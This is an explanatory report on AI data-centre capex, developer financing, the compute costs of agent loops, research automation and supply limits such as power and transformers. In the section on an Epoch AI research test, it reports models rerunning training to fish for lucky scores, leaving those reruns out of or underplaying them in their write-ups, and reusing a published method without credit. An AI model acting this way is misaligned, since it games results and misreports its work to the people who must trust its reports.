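# Capital investment in AI agents and data centres, and what it means for the resources and power of AI developers

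## Who is spending on AI data centres, on what, and how much

An AI data centre is one or more buildings full of specialised chips and the power supplies, cooling and cabling that keep them running. Companies use these sites for training, which means making an AI model, and inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests or do tasks. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026 on buildings, machines and other long-lived equipment, mostly for AI. Amazon and Google have told investors to expect higher spending in 2027.

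Much of the newest demand comes from AI agents. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment and reading the results before continuing.

The spending raises questions about power as well as profit, because training or running an advanced model takes a great deal of computing capacity, which few companies can afford. Those companies might come to dominate a market, decide how the most capable AI systems behave, or press governments to do what they want. Whether they could do these things depends a good deal on who pays whom, and for what.

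### One dollar, from investor to chip factory and back

Suppose an investor pays one dollar for new shares in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI is a frontier developer, a company or division that builds the most capable AI models. Other frontier developers include Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by three economists at the Bank of Italy (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), maps the industry this dollar enters and finds that a developer's largest costs are skilled staff and computing capacity.

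People in the industry call that capacity "compute" and measure it by the number and speed of working chips. A common unit is the H100-equivalent, the peak speed of one H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022. They more often measure the size of a data centre in gigawatts (GW). A gigawatt is a billion watts of electrical power, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly rented their compute, so a large part of their spending goes to cloud providers. The largest cloud and data-centre owners, known as hyperscalers, are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, though Meta builds mainly for its own apps and models. Small customers pay by the hour for each chip they use, while frontier developers sign compute commitments, which are contracts to buy or lease compute in future years. Developers often have to pay for this compute even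 if they don't use it.

The cloud provider spends some of the rent on electricity and staff, and puts the rest towards the cost of the site. Builders construct the building, firms such as Schneider Electric supply the electrical and cooling equipment, and companies such as Dell and Supermicro supply the racks of servers. The cost of the site is capital expenditure, or capex, which is money a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment.

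Chips are the largest cost inside an AI data centre, and the money spent on them is split among a dozen companies on three continents. Nvidia is the leading designer, with AMD and Broadcom as smaller rivals. These companies outsource manufacturing, mainly to TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea. Micron and several Asian firms supply the memory, and companies such as ASML in the Netherlands sell machines to the chip factories.

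The cloud provider first buys the chips and builds the data centre, using its own cash or borrowed money, and the developer then pays rent over the following years. If the developer cannot pay, the cloud provider is left with the building and ageing chips.

Companies also have to earn this money back from customers. A business that builds an AI model into its own software pays by the token, a short piece of text. Office workers and consumers more often pay a monthly subscription. With agents, sellers are moving towards charging by use. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, reported that the number of customers paying this way for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, grew by more than 75% in the third quarter of 2026. On GitHub, Microsoft's site for programmers, the use of paid credits for agent features had more than doubled. Amazon (2026) reported that Bedrock, its service for selling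 access to many developers' models, handled nearly 17 times as many tokens as a year before. The largest American companies increased their spending on Bedrock nearly sevenfold. These growth rates come from the sellers and lack dollar amounts, so they show that demand is rising fast but not whether it covers the cost of the data centres.

Most of the companies have more than one role in this chain. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and sells complete TPU systems to other firms. It also owns data centres, trains Gemini and sells it to the public. A company that sells chips or compute to a developer can also invest in it or give it credit, which is called supplier financing. Amazon, for example, invests in Anthropic and also rents it computers.

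### Three kinds of power

Arguments about AI spending often use the word "power" for several different things. It helps to fix three meanings before looking at the amounts.

Market power is the ability to keep prices high or rivals out, and it probably already exists in the chip industry. Carpinelli and colleagues describe the main parts of the hardware industry as oligopolies, in which a few firms earn high margins and large barriers to entry protect them from new competitors. A factory for the most advanced chips costs tens of billions of dollars, and running it takes know-how that competitors find hard to copy.

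Control over AI systems is the ability to decide what advanced models are built, what they do and who may use them. A chip maker with enormous market power may have very little control of this kind. Amazon rents computers to OpenAI and sells access to OpenAI's models, but OpenAI trains those models and chooses how they respond. A developer can give up much of its control by publishing an open-weight model, because anyone can download the model's parameters and, with enough compute, run and alter the model.

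Political influence is the ability to shape laws, elections and government decisions. Having money or owning something that a government badly needs helps a company gain influence, but a company can have plenty of it without an AI model.

One kind of power may lead to another. A developer with high profits can buy more compute, and a government that depends on a company's models may hesitate to regulate it. Capex figures show who is acquiring the machines, but each of these further steps needs its own evidence, however large the spending.

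### What four companies spent in 2026

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tallies capital spending by the four biggest spenders each quarter. In the third quarter of 2026 they spent just over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier and 22% more than in the previous quarter. That quarter's total was 84% of what they spent in all of 2024.

| Company | Capex, third quarter of 2026 | Change on a year earlier | Share of the quarter's revenue | Expected capex for 2026 |
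|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7bn | +118% | 39% | about $220bn |
| Google (Alphabet) | $51.4bn | +114% | 40% | $195–205bn |
| Microsoft | $45.2bn | about +30% | 49% | about $170bn |
| Meta | $34.9bn | +80% | 54% | $135–145bn |
| Total | $210.2bn | +84% | 43% | $720–740bn |

The total agrees well with the companies' results. Rijo (2026) cites $51,355 million from the accounts of Alphabet, Google's parent company, in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. Bishop (2026) gives the same $45.2 billion for Microsoft in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations*, and Gerut (2026) gives the same $34.9 billion for Meta in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*.

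Amazon's figure can be checked indirectly from its own release. Free cash flow is the cash a business brings in minus what it spends on property and equipment. Amazon brought in $168.3 billion over the twelve months to September and ended with free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion, so it must have spent about $210.7 billion on property and equipment. The same calculation for the year before gives $115.9 billion. The difference of $94.8 billion matches the increase Amazon reported, which it attributed mainly to AI.

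The totals depend slightly on how capex is defined. 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, a Chinese report on Amazon's call with investors, puts the company's quarterly capex at $75.9 billion. Fitzgerald's figure is higher because it includes finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases. The gap is wider for Microsoft, whose capex was $39.4 billion in cash and $45.2 billion in total, according to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026). Using the lower figure for both companies reduces the four-company total to about $202 billion. The definition affects growth rates more. Microsoft's cash payments more than doubled in a year, while its total capex, working backwards from Fitzgerald's 84%, rose by only about 30%.

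The forecasts for the year need similar care. They add up correctly, and *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) gives the same expectations for Amazon and Microsoft. Microsoft's $170 billion is for the calendar year, not its financial year, which ends in June. But the four companies had spent about $515 billion by the end of September, so they would have to spend another $205–225 billion in the last quarter to meet the forecasts. Google alone would have to spend $63–73 billion, well above any quarter in its history. Delays are possible. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion in October because other firms were late in delivering data-centre capacity.

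Not all of this spending is for AI. Amazon's $220 billion also pays for robots, semiconductors and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*), and Fitzgerald assigns only $51.1 billion of the company's third-quarter spending to its cloud business. But the four-company total leaves out Oracle, SpaceX (whose AI business makes the Grok models) and smaller cloud firms such as CoreWeave. Melissa Otto, an S&P Global analyst cited by Gerut, gives a wider measure of spending on technology infrastructure, which was $404 billion in 2025 and is expected to reach $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027.

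Most of the money goes on short-lived equipment. Google told investors that servers and networking equipment took about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the quarter, and data centres the other 35%. It expects the servers to last six years and the data centres between seven and forty. *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026) reports that about three quarters of Microsoft's capex went on short-lived assets, mainly processors, and that the company added 24 data centres in the quarter. A company that wants to keep its place in AI has to replace much of its equipment within about six years, whereas a railway or a power station works for decades.

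A company can report a large profit while spending more cash than it brings in, because accountants spread the cost of capex over the life of the asset. A server that costs $30,000 and lasts six years reduces profit by $5,000 a year, a charge called depreciation. In the third quarter Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment but recorded only $8.4 billion of depreciation. Its profit was $26.2 billion and its free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion. Amazon and Meta also had negative free cash flow in the quarter. Depreciation on the machines bought in 2026 will reduce profits until about 2032, regardless of how much customers pay to use them.

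### How large this is beside the whole economy

The United States produces a little over $30 trillion of goods and services a year, and the world roughly $120 trillion. Spending of $730 billion therefore equals a little over 2% of US output and about 0.6% of world output, which are large shares for four companies. These percentages only give a sense of scale, because the companies build all over the world and gross domestic product (GDP) counts something different from spending. About half of global data-centre capacity is in the United States, according to most of the estimates that Carpinelli and colleagues cite.

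GDP measures what a country produces. If an American data centre buys a server for $100,000, and $80,000 of that is for imported parts, statisticians add $100,000 to investment and subtract $80,000 for imports, which leaves $20,000 of American production. Construction workers' wages count in full. Because Asian factories make most AI chips and assemble many of the servers, a data centre boom can raise American investment sharply but add much less to American output.

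Carpinelli and colleagues found this pattern in the figures for 2025. Investment in information technology grew at annualised rates of 36%, 20% and 5% in the first three quarters, and purchases of computers and related equipment grew at 104%, 62% and 46%. There had been no rise like the first quarter's in the United States since IBM launched its personal computers in the 1980s. Total private investment grew by 7.1%, 4.4% and 1%. Information technology contributed 7.6, 4.5 and 1.3 percentage points, so all other private investment, including housing and factories, shrank slightly overall. After subtracting imports, the economists judged AI's contribution to GDP growth more limited than the headline figures suggest.

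Two things weaken the comparison with AI spending. The statistical category covers all computers and software, and software, much of it unrelated to AI, is about three times as large as hardware. The figures also stop in September 2025, before capex nearly doubled again. The effect of imports should still apply in 2026, but the size of the boost has surely changed.

A finished data centre also adds to GDP by selling its services. Carpinelli and colleagues calculated that sales from the new sites could soon contribute about as much to GDP as investment did during the construction boom, if the machines are used as heavily as before and prices hold. Both conditions depend on customers, and the economists list uncertain demand as a risk for the following years, along with the need to replace equipment so soon.

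### What the developers have to spend

Amazon and Microsoft can pay for much of their building with money from their existing businesses. OpenAI has to raise money from outside investors, and this became harder in the autumn of 2026. It had raised $122 billion in March, and in September it sought up to $30 billion more. On 6 November it received $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, below the $1.5 trillion it had first sought, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). The investors included SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund.

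That $11 billion was meant as the first instalment of a round whose target OpenAI had lowered to $20 billion. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) relays an early December *Financial Times* report that the company had extended the deadline for the rest. One adviser told the newspaper that none of its wealthy clients wanted to take part. The total raised so far is slightly uncertain. *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) cites a higher amount from a 12 November CNBC report, but the later *Financial Times* report still gives about $11 billion, and the round was open on 6 December according to *El Financial Times enfría la ronda de financiación de OpenAI* (Qué!, 2026). The *Financial Times* also put OpenAI's third-quarter loss at $13 billion. Although a loss is not the same as cash spent, $11 billion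 would not last OpenAI long by either measure.

In February OpenAI told investors that it aimed to spend around $600 billion on compute by 2030. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that a July presentation, prepared for a computing deal, put the figure at about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030. The July figure is 43% higher, but part of the increase may reflect different labels, since the February figure was for compute and the July figure was for compute and infrastructure. The July figure averages about $171 billion a year, which is about what Microsoft expects to spend on capex in 2026.

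Yet between May and July, OpenAI's forecast of the cash it will use up over the same years fell from about $305 billion to $278 billion. Stan attributes this to partners financing much of the construction, which lets OpenAI's plans grow without OpenAI paying for all of it at once. Revenue is the other part of the explanation. OpenAI expects $350 billion in 2030, nearly ten times the roughly $36 billion for 2026. By the end of September, its sales were running at an annual rate of $50 billion, up 77% on the year, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). Growth of 77% a year for four years would take $36 billion to about $353 billion, so the plan needs OpenAI to keep up its present pace until the end of the decade, but growth usually slows as a company gets bigger.

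Google and Meta also develop AI, but they can draw on cash from their advertising businesses. Alphabet's businesses brought in $42.3 billion of cash in the third quarter, nearly four times what OpenAI received in November. Its capex exceeded that, and Alphabet more than covered the gap by borrowing $28.7 billion and selling $12.4 billion of new shares, as Rijo reported. Meta's businesses brought in about $33 billion, judging from its capex and its free cash flow of minus $2.1 billion. Meta (2026) reported that operating income fell 37% to $13.0 billion in the same quarter, after a $10 billion legal settlement. Neither company publishes what its AI research costs or earns, so outsiders can't tell how much of that cash supports Gemini or Meta's Muse models. Anthropic, which has no advertising business, raised more than $100 billion on the stock market in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion,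 well short of the $2 trillion that investors had earlier expected.

### Why these figures must not be added together

News about AI investment mixes four kinds of number: money raised, valuations, spending commitments and capital expenditure (capex). OpenAI raised $11 billion, has a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and has made chip and data-centre commitments that The Information, a technology news site, put at more than $665 billion in July, as Deutscher reports. Capex for OpenAI mostly appears in the accounts of the companies that build for it.

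Investors paid $11 billion in November for a little under 1% of OpenAI. The $1.25 trillion valuation, which OpenAI cannot spend, is the price they paid per share multiplied by the total number of shares.

Commitments are promises to spend in later years. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's filing showed $1.08 trillion of them at the end of September, stretching past 2031. This total consists of $924 billion in purchase commitments and $152 billion in leases that had not begun and other obligations, and it is more than five times Alphabet's capex for 2026. When Alphabet takes delivery of a chip and pays for it, the purchase moves from commitments to capex, so adding this year's commitments to next year's capex counts the chip twice. Some of the total, such as electricity, will never become capex. Contracts between companies can also be counted twice. Amazon's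 cloud business reported a $578 billion backlog of customer orders, and OpenAI is one of those customers, so the same agreement can appear in both OpenAI's commitments and Amazon's backlog.

In a hypothetical case, a cloud firm announces that it will spend $30 billion on a new site. A developer signs a contract to rent the site for five years at $9 billion a year, or $45 billion in all. A chip maker then invests $10 billion in the developer.

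| Announcement | Headline | New buildings and machines |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud firm builds a site | $30bn | $30bn |
| Developer signs a five-year rental | $45bn | $0 |
| Chip maker invests in the developer | $10bn | $0 |
| Total | $85bn | $30bn |

The headline figures add up to $85 billion, but only $30 billion of that is new physical capital. The cloud firm hopes the rent will recover its $30 billion and also cover electricity, repairs, interest and profit. The chip maker's $10 billion covers the developer's first year of rent, with $1 billion left over. If $20 billion of the site's cost goes on that chip maker's chips, its investment is helping to pay for its own sales. If the $10 billion bought 2% of the developer, the developer is valued at $500 billion, and someone could mistakenly add that to the $85 billion and report a $585 billion boom around one site.

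Hyperscalers' capex can also understate data-centre spending, because it leaves out some construction. Meta has agreed to pay 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, and to rent the finished sites from 2028 and 2029. Other investors are paying the remaining $33 billion or so. Fitzgerald was not sure that even Meta's 20% would appear in its reported capex.

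## Why AI agents need so much computing power

A chatbot replies once and waits for the next question, but an agent may run its model fifty or a hundred times to finish a job. Each time, the model has to process nearly everything that has happened so far, so one job can use as much computing power as dozens of ordinary replies.

### How the agent loop works

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to find out why an online shop charges sales tax twice. The agent consists of an AI model and an ordinary computer program, known as a harness, which passes text to the model and carries out its commands. They work in a loop:

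1. The harness sends the model a block of text, the context. At first this holds general instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the programmer's request.
2. The model reads the context and writes a command, such as one to open the file that calculates prices.
3. The harness runs the command and adds both the command and its result, here the contents of the file, to the end of the context.
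4. The harness sends the longer context to the model, which reads all of it and writes the next command.

The loop ends when the model writes a final answer instead of a command. The model keeps no memory between steps, so the harness has to supply the whole history every time. At step 40, for example, the model is still processing the file it opened at step 1.

A short formula gives the amount of reading. Let c be the number of tokens in the starting context, t the number that each step adds, and n the number of steps. The model reads c tokens at the first step, c + t at the second, c + 2t at the third and c + (n−1)t at the last. These add up to:

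total input tokens = n·c + t·n(n−1)/2

The n·c part counts the starting context once for every step, and the rest counts the growing history. For example, an agent might start with a context of 10,000 tokens (about 7,500 English words) and add 2,000 tokens at each of 50 steps. The starting context accounts for 50 × 10,000 = 500,000 tokens and the history for 2,000 × 50 × 49 / 2 = 2,450,000. Over the 50 steps, the model reads 2.95 million tokens, which is 295 times the 10,000 it would read for a single reply to the same request.

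The number of tokens an agent reads grows faster than the number of steps in its job. In this example, the history is longer than the starting context after 11 steps, and doubling the job to 100 steps raises the total to 10.9 million tokens, 3.7 times as many. The model's maximum context limits this growth. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable widely available model, accepts up to one million tokens of context, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 API Pricing & Speed* (2026), and this job would reach that limit after about 500 steps. Before then the harness has to summarise or delete some of the history, and many harnesses do so early to save money, so the formula overstates how many tokens the agent reads in very long jobs.

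### What fifty steps cost

Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (Franzen 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). Output costs more because a model writes tokens one at a time but can process many input tokens at once. If the model writes 500 of the 2,000 tokens added at each step, the job costs $23.60 for input and $1.00 for output, a total of $24.60, compared with 10 cents for a single reply of 500 tokens.

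Few customers pay the full $24.60, because the model has already processed most of the input at earlier steps. As a model processes text, it calculates a set of numbers for each token. With caching, the provider can keep these numbers in memory and reuse them at the next step, as long as the earlier text has not changed. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for cached text, a fortieth of the normal price, as Vonk (2026) notes in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*. In the fifty-step job, only 108,000 input tokens are new, and they cost $0.86. The 2.84 million repeated tokens cost $0.57. With $1.00 for output, the total is $2.43. Anthropic also charges for writing text into the cache, so a real bill would be a little higher.

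Caching cuts the bill by about 90%, but the job still costs 24 times as much as the single reply. Even with caching, the stored numbers take up memory, and the model still has to compare each new token with all the earlier ones.

Prices have fallen quickly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable* page lists the June prices of Fable 5, including a 90% discount for cached text. In September, Anthropic cut the cached price by a further 75%, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1, cuts cached token pricing by 75%*.

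| Model and month | Price per million tokens: input / cached / output | Fifty steps without caching | Fifty steps with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June 2026 | $10 / $1.00 / $50 | $30.75 | $5.17 |
| Fable 5.1, September 2026 | $10 / $0.25 / $50 | $30.75 | $3.04 |
| Fable 5.2, November 2026 | $8 / $0.20 / $40 | $24.60 | $2.43 |

The same job became 53% cheaper in five months, but lower token prices do not always reduce users' bills. In *Two Meters*, a developer writing as paddo (2026) priced ten days of personal agent use. Cached text made up 67% of the cost over 8,002 turns with Fable 5. September's price cut would have halved that bill if usage had stayed the same. Subscribers, who pay a flat fee and gain nothing from cheaper cached tokens, complained that Fable 5.1 used up their five-hour allowance in as little as 15 to 20 minutes.

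People also run several agents at once. An agent that finishes the fifty-step job every fifteen minutes costs about $78 over an eight-hour day. Four agents cost $311, or $934 a day if they run day and night. Splitting one job among several agents changes the cost much less. Five agents taking ten steps each would read only 950,000 tokens in total, because none of them builds up a long history, but each has to read the starting context for itself. With caching, the bill is $2.28, only slightly less than for one agent. Parallel agents increase the demand for compute mainly because they let one person start more jobs.

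Many people now work this way. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other office work. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, fastest among people who were not software developers. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. Among individual users, the share who set at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold. All of the researchers worked for OpenAI or had contracts with it, and the task lengths are estimates, but the growth is so large that even considerable errors would not account for it.

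### Agents in revenue and rental prices

The demand also shows up in sales, most sharply at Anthropic. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $9 billion at the start of 2026 and $30 billion by the end of March. Annualised revenue is a short period's sales scaled up to a full year, so monthly sales rose from about $0.75 billion to $2.5 billion. Epoch AI linked the surge in demand particularly to coding and agents, and considered such fast growth almost certainly unsustainable.

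Anthropic's accounts support these numbers. Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, 14 times the figure for the first half of 2025. The second quarter accounted for $11.6 billion of that, which leaves $4.7 billion for the first. That is about what the company would have taken in if monthly revenue had risen steadily from $0.75 billion to $2.5 billion. The number of businesses spending more than $100,000 a year with Anthropic rose from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900.

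Anthropic's revenue growth then slowed from nearly 150% in the second quarter to 45% in the third, when revenue reached $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown mostly to the products: customers disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models, Fable had problems over data retention, and OpenAI's Astra model was impressive. Some people also claim that use drops in the summer. If Mowshowitz is right, some of the demand moved to OpenAI rather than disappearing. Growth of 45% a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year if it lasted.

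Neither company separates agents from ordinary chat in these figures, so the evidence linking agents to revenue is circumstantial. The timing is consistent with a link, and so is the calculation for the fifty-step job. A customer who switches from single replies to agents can spend far more without making more requests.

The price of renting chips also rose. By May 2026 an hour's use of a GPU, the kind of chip that Nvidia sells for AI, cost about 30% more than at the start of the year, according to Epoch AI. This is unusual, because new AI chips offer about 30% more computing power per dollar each year, which should make existing ones cheaper to rent. Supply had also grown, with the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripling in 2025. Epoch AI thought OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause, since both had signed large new contracts. Anthropic had agreed to rent an entire data centre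 from a competitor, xAI. A price rise like this first affects small firms that rent by the hour, while a developer with a long contract may have fixed its price in advance.

### Agents that do AI research

AI developers also use their own agents heavily. The median researcher at OpenAI used $14 worth of AI a day in late March, according to Tunguz (2026) on an investor's blog. By mid-August the median was above $600, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published in September. By November, when OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the median had reached $2,400 a day and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000, as EconoTimes reports in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Emberson estimates in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that use had been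 doubling about every month. The median's last monthly rise was slower, at 62%.

At Fable 5.2's prices, $2,400 a day would pay for about ten agents repeating the fifty-step job day and night. That daily amount adds up to $600,000 per researcher over 250 working days. OpenAI does not actually pay this much, because the figures are based on the prices it charges customers. Part of the rise comes from researchers switching to more expensive models.

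In August, OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The share of tasks the agents completed without human help also rose between March and October, from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

These rates vary a lot with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code for running models and serving them to users. This weakness matters for the demand for compute because better serving code could let the same chips handle more customers. OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, which could have raised or lowered the rates without any change in ability. In the September report, an AI classifier judged which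 tasks succeeded, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test. Epoch AI gave two models, Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a better way of training a model after its initial training. Human researchers had recently published such a method, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper or had internet access. Each had to come up with ideas, write the code, run experiments and decide what to try next.

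Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. Epoch AI reduced the figure to 15% after accounting for how much Sol's method slowed training and excluding gains from rerunning experiments. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it was doing so "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol left these reruns out of its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. A company using such agents would have to pay people to check every result.

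Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper in their training data. Astra scored best by partly rebuilding the published method without crediting it, but neither model fully solved the task. This suggests that the agents had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as thinking of one. The test covers only one invention, and the models might have done better or worse on another.

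OpenAI's figures and Epoch AI's test are compatible because OpenAI counted tasks that its researchers had chosen and defined, most of them a few hours long, while Epoch AI asked for a whole research project. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, based on two case studies, similarly distinguishes tasks with an easily checked answer, where agents make progress, from the less structured work that makes up much of AI research. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six recent models on Epoch AI's own office work, and none reached the standard expected of an employee.

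### From compute to better agents and back

Developers hope that these uses of agents will reinforce each other. Compute makes agents better, better agents speed up research, the research produces models that customers want, and the revenue buys more compute. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's stock-market filing as putting this loop at the core of its business plan and warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it cannot complete the loop. If the loop worked well enough, a developer that started with more compute could keep extending its lead. There is some evidence for every part of the loop, but much less for some parts than for others.

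More compute seems to produce better agents. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year up to the end of 2025, roughly in line with growth in the compute used for the largest training runs, and the models improved throughout. But training methods, data and harnesses also improved, and public figures do not show how much of the progress came from compute alone. Compute can also be wasted. In Epoch AI's experiment, Sol and Fable 5 had thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time but no good idea to test, so they used some of it on reruns.

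Agents make some research work faster. In a small randomised trial by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, people had eight hours to speed up a program for training a model. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using an older model, Opus 4.6, achieved in eight (*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, 2026). They were therefore 1.8 times as fast, but the trial compared two AI models, so it does not measure how much faster people work with AI than without it. The task also had a clear measure of success. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also at METR, found that the abilities useful for AI research are advancing fast and becoming harder to measure.

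Work on OpenAI's own software gives a rough upper limit on how much time AI saves developers. Epoch AI asked AI judges how long an experienced engineer without AI would have taken to do each day's work by 41 Codex developers. In the second quarter of 2026, the judges estimated more than 24 hours for 8% of the days when a developer contributed, up from 2% a year earlier. These estimates exaggerate the time saved, because without AI the developers would have built less, or built something simpler.

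Even if agents make coding much faster, a whole project speeds up much less. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 60 of them spent writing code and watching training runs. If agents do that part five times faster, it takes 12 days and the project takes 52, so research goes 1.9 times as fast. If agents did it instantly, the other 40 days would remain. OpenAI expects that in its own research, too, the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of people's time and hold back progress. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote. The company describes people as "still central" to AI development (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

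Agents use chips that researchers also need for experiments. The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August, but the company's supply of compute had also grown, so agents do not explain all of the increase. Researchers readily use whatever compute they have. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra for security reasons, and in the following week the number of GPUs assigned to that class of model fell by 59%. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Researchers also value the agents highly. In OpenAI's November survey, which posed the choice as a hypothetical, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its staff, to keep them.

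How much all this speeds up overall AI progress is still guesswork. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, argue that the debate rests on less reliable data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve them.

Faster research does not reliably bring in more revenue. Anthropic's third quarter suggests that customers compare models and will move to a better one, so a developer gains less if its rivals speed up by the same amount. When prices fall, as they did for the fifty-step job, customers also keep part of the benefit. Automated research probably contributed little to the sales boom of early 2026. In late March, at the end of Anthropic's fastest quarter, the median OpenAI researcher was using only $14 of AI a day. Anthropic's researchers may have used more, but people with modest help from AI did most of the research behind the models that drove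 the boom.

Developers can turn revenue into compute much more dependably. Anthropic roughly doubled its compute spending between the first and second quarters, from about $3 billion to $6 billion, while its revenue was about twice its compute costs. But when rental prices rise, compute grows less than spending. At prices 30% higher, $6 billion rents only as much compute as $4.6 billion did before.

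The supply of compute is a more lasting limit. Epoch AI considered a case in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. After five years, they would hold about 80%, and their compute could then grow only slightly faster than the world's. Continuing to quadruple it would require AI capital spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thought this feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

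## Electricity, building sites and chips as limits on growth

A company with $10 billion for a new data centre may wait years before it can run any chips there. It needs land, permission to build, a very large supply of electricity, and equipment that only a few factories make. The opening date depends on whichever of these takes longest to get, and spending more does not always shorten the wait.

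### From an empty field to working chips

The company first looks for a site. A traditional data centre draws 10 to 25 megawatts (a megawatt is a thousandth of a gigawatt), but a large AI site can draw more than 100. That is as much as 100,000 households use, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises on energy policy. Few places have that much spare power close to cheap land and fast data cables. After finding one, the company usually has to ask the town to rezone the land and the state to grant environmental permits.

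A company building a data centre applies to the local utility for a connection to the grid. The utility checks whether its power stations and lines can carry the extra load in the busiest hours of the year. If they can't, it has to build more before the site can run at full power, and a new high-voltage line can take four to eight years.

On site, transformers lower the voltage in stages, and switchgear cuts the current if something fails. By 2027, a single server rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households, according to the IEA report *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026). Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, which the cooling system has to carry outdoors. Demand also swings sharply from second to second, so many sites need batteries.

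Chips are usually the last part of a data centre to be installed. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Spencer and Singh expect a shortage of this memory to last until at least the end of 2027.

Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* gives average American waiting times for the equipment in the second quarter of 2025, and pv magazine (2026) cites analysts at PwC, an accounting and consulting firm, on waits for the largest transformers. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's digest of Spencer and Singh's report, covers waits for turbines and memory.

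| Equipment | Typical wait | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Switchgear | 44 weeks | Wood Mackenzie |
| High-end memory | 1–2 years | *The IEA Weighs in* |
| Power transformers | 128 weeks | Wood Mackenzie |
| Transformers for power stations | 143 weeks | Wood Mackenzie |
| Largest transformers | up to 4 years | pv magazine |
| Gas turbines | 5 years | *The IEA Weighs in* |

These waits overlap. Suppose a company orders everything on the same day and needs two years to build. If the grid has room, the site opens after about two and a half years, when the transformers arrive. If the company needs its own gas turbines, it waits five years. A rival that reserved transformers a year before choosing its site could open in two years, so a shortage that delays one company may hardly affect another.

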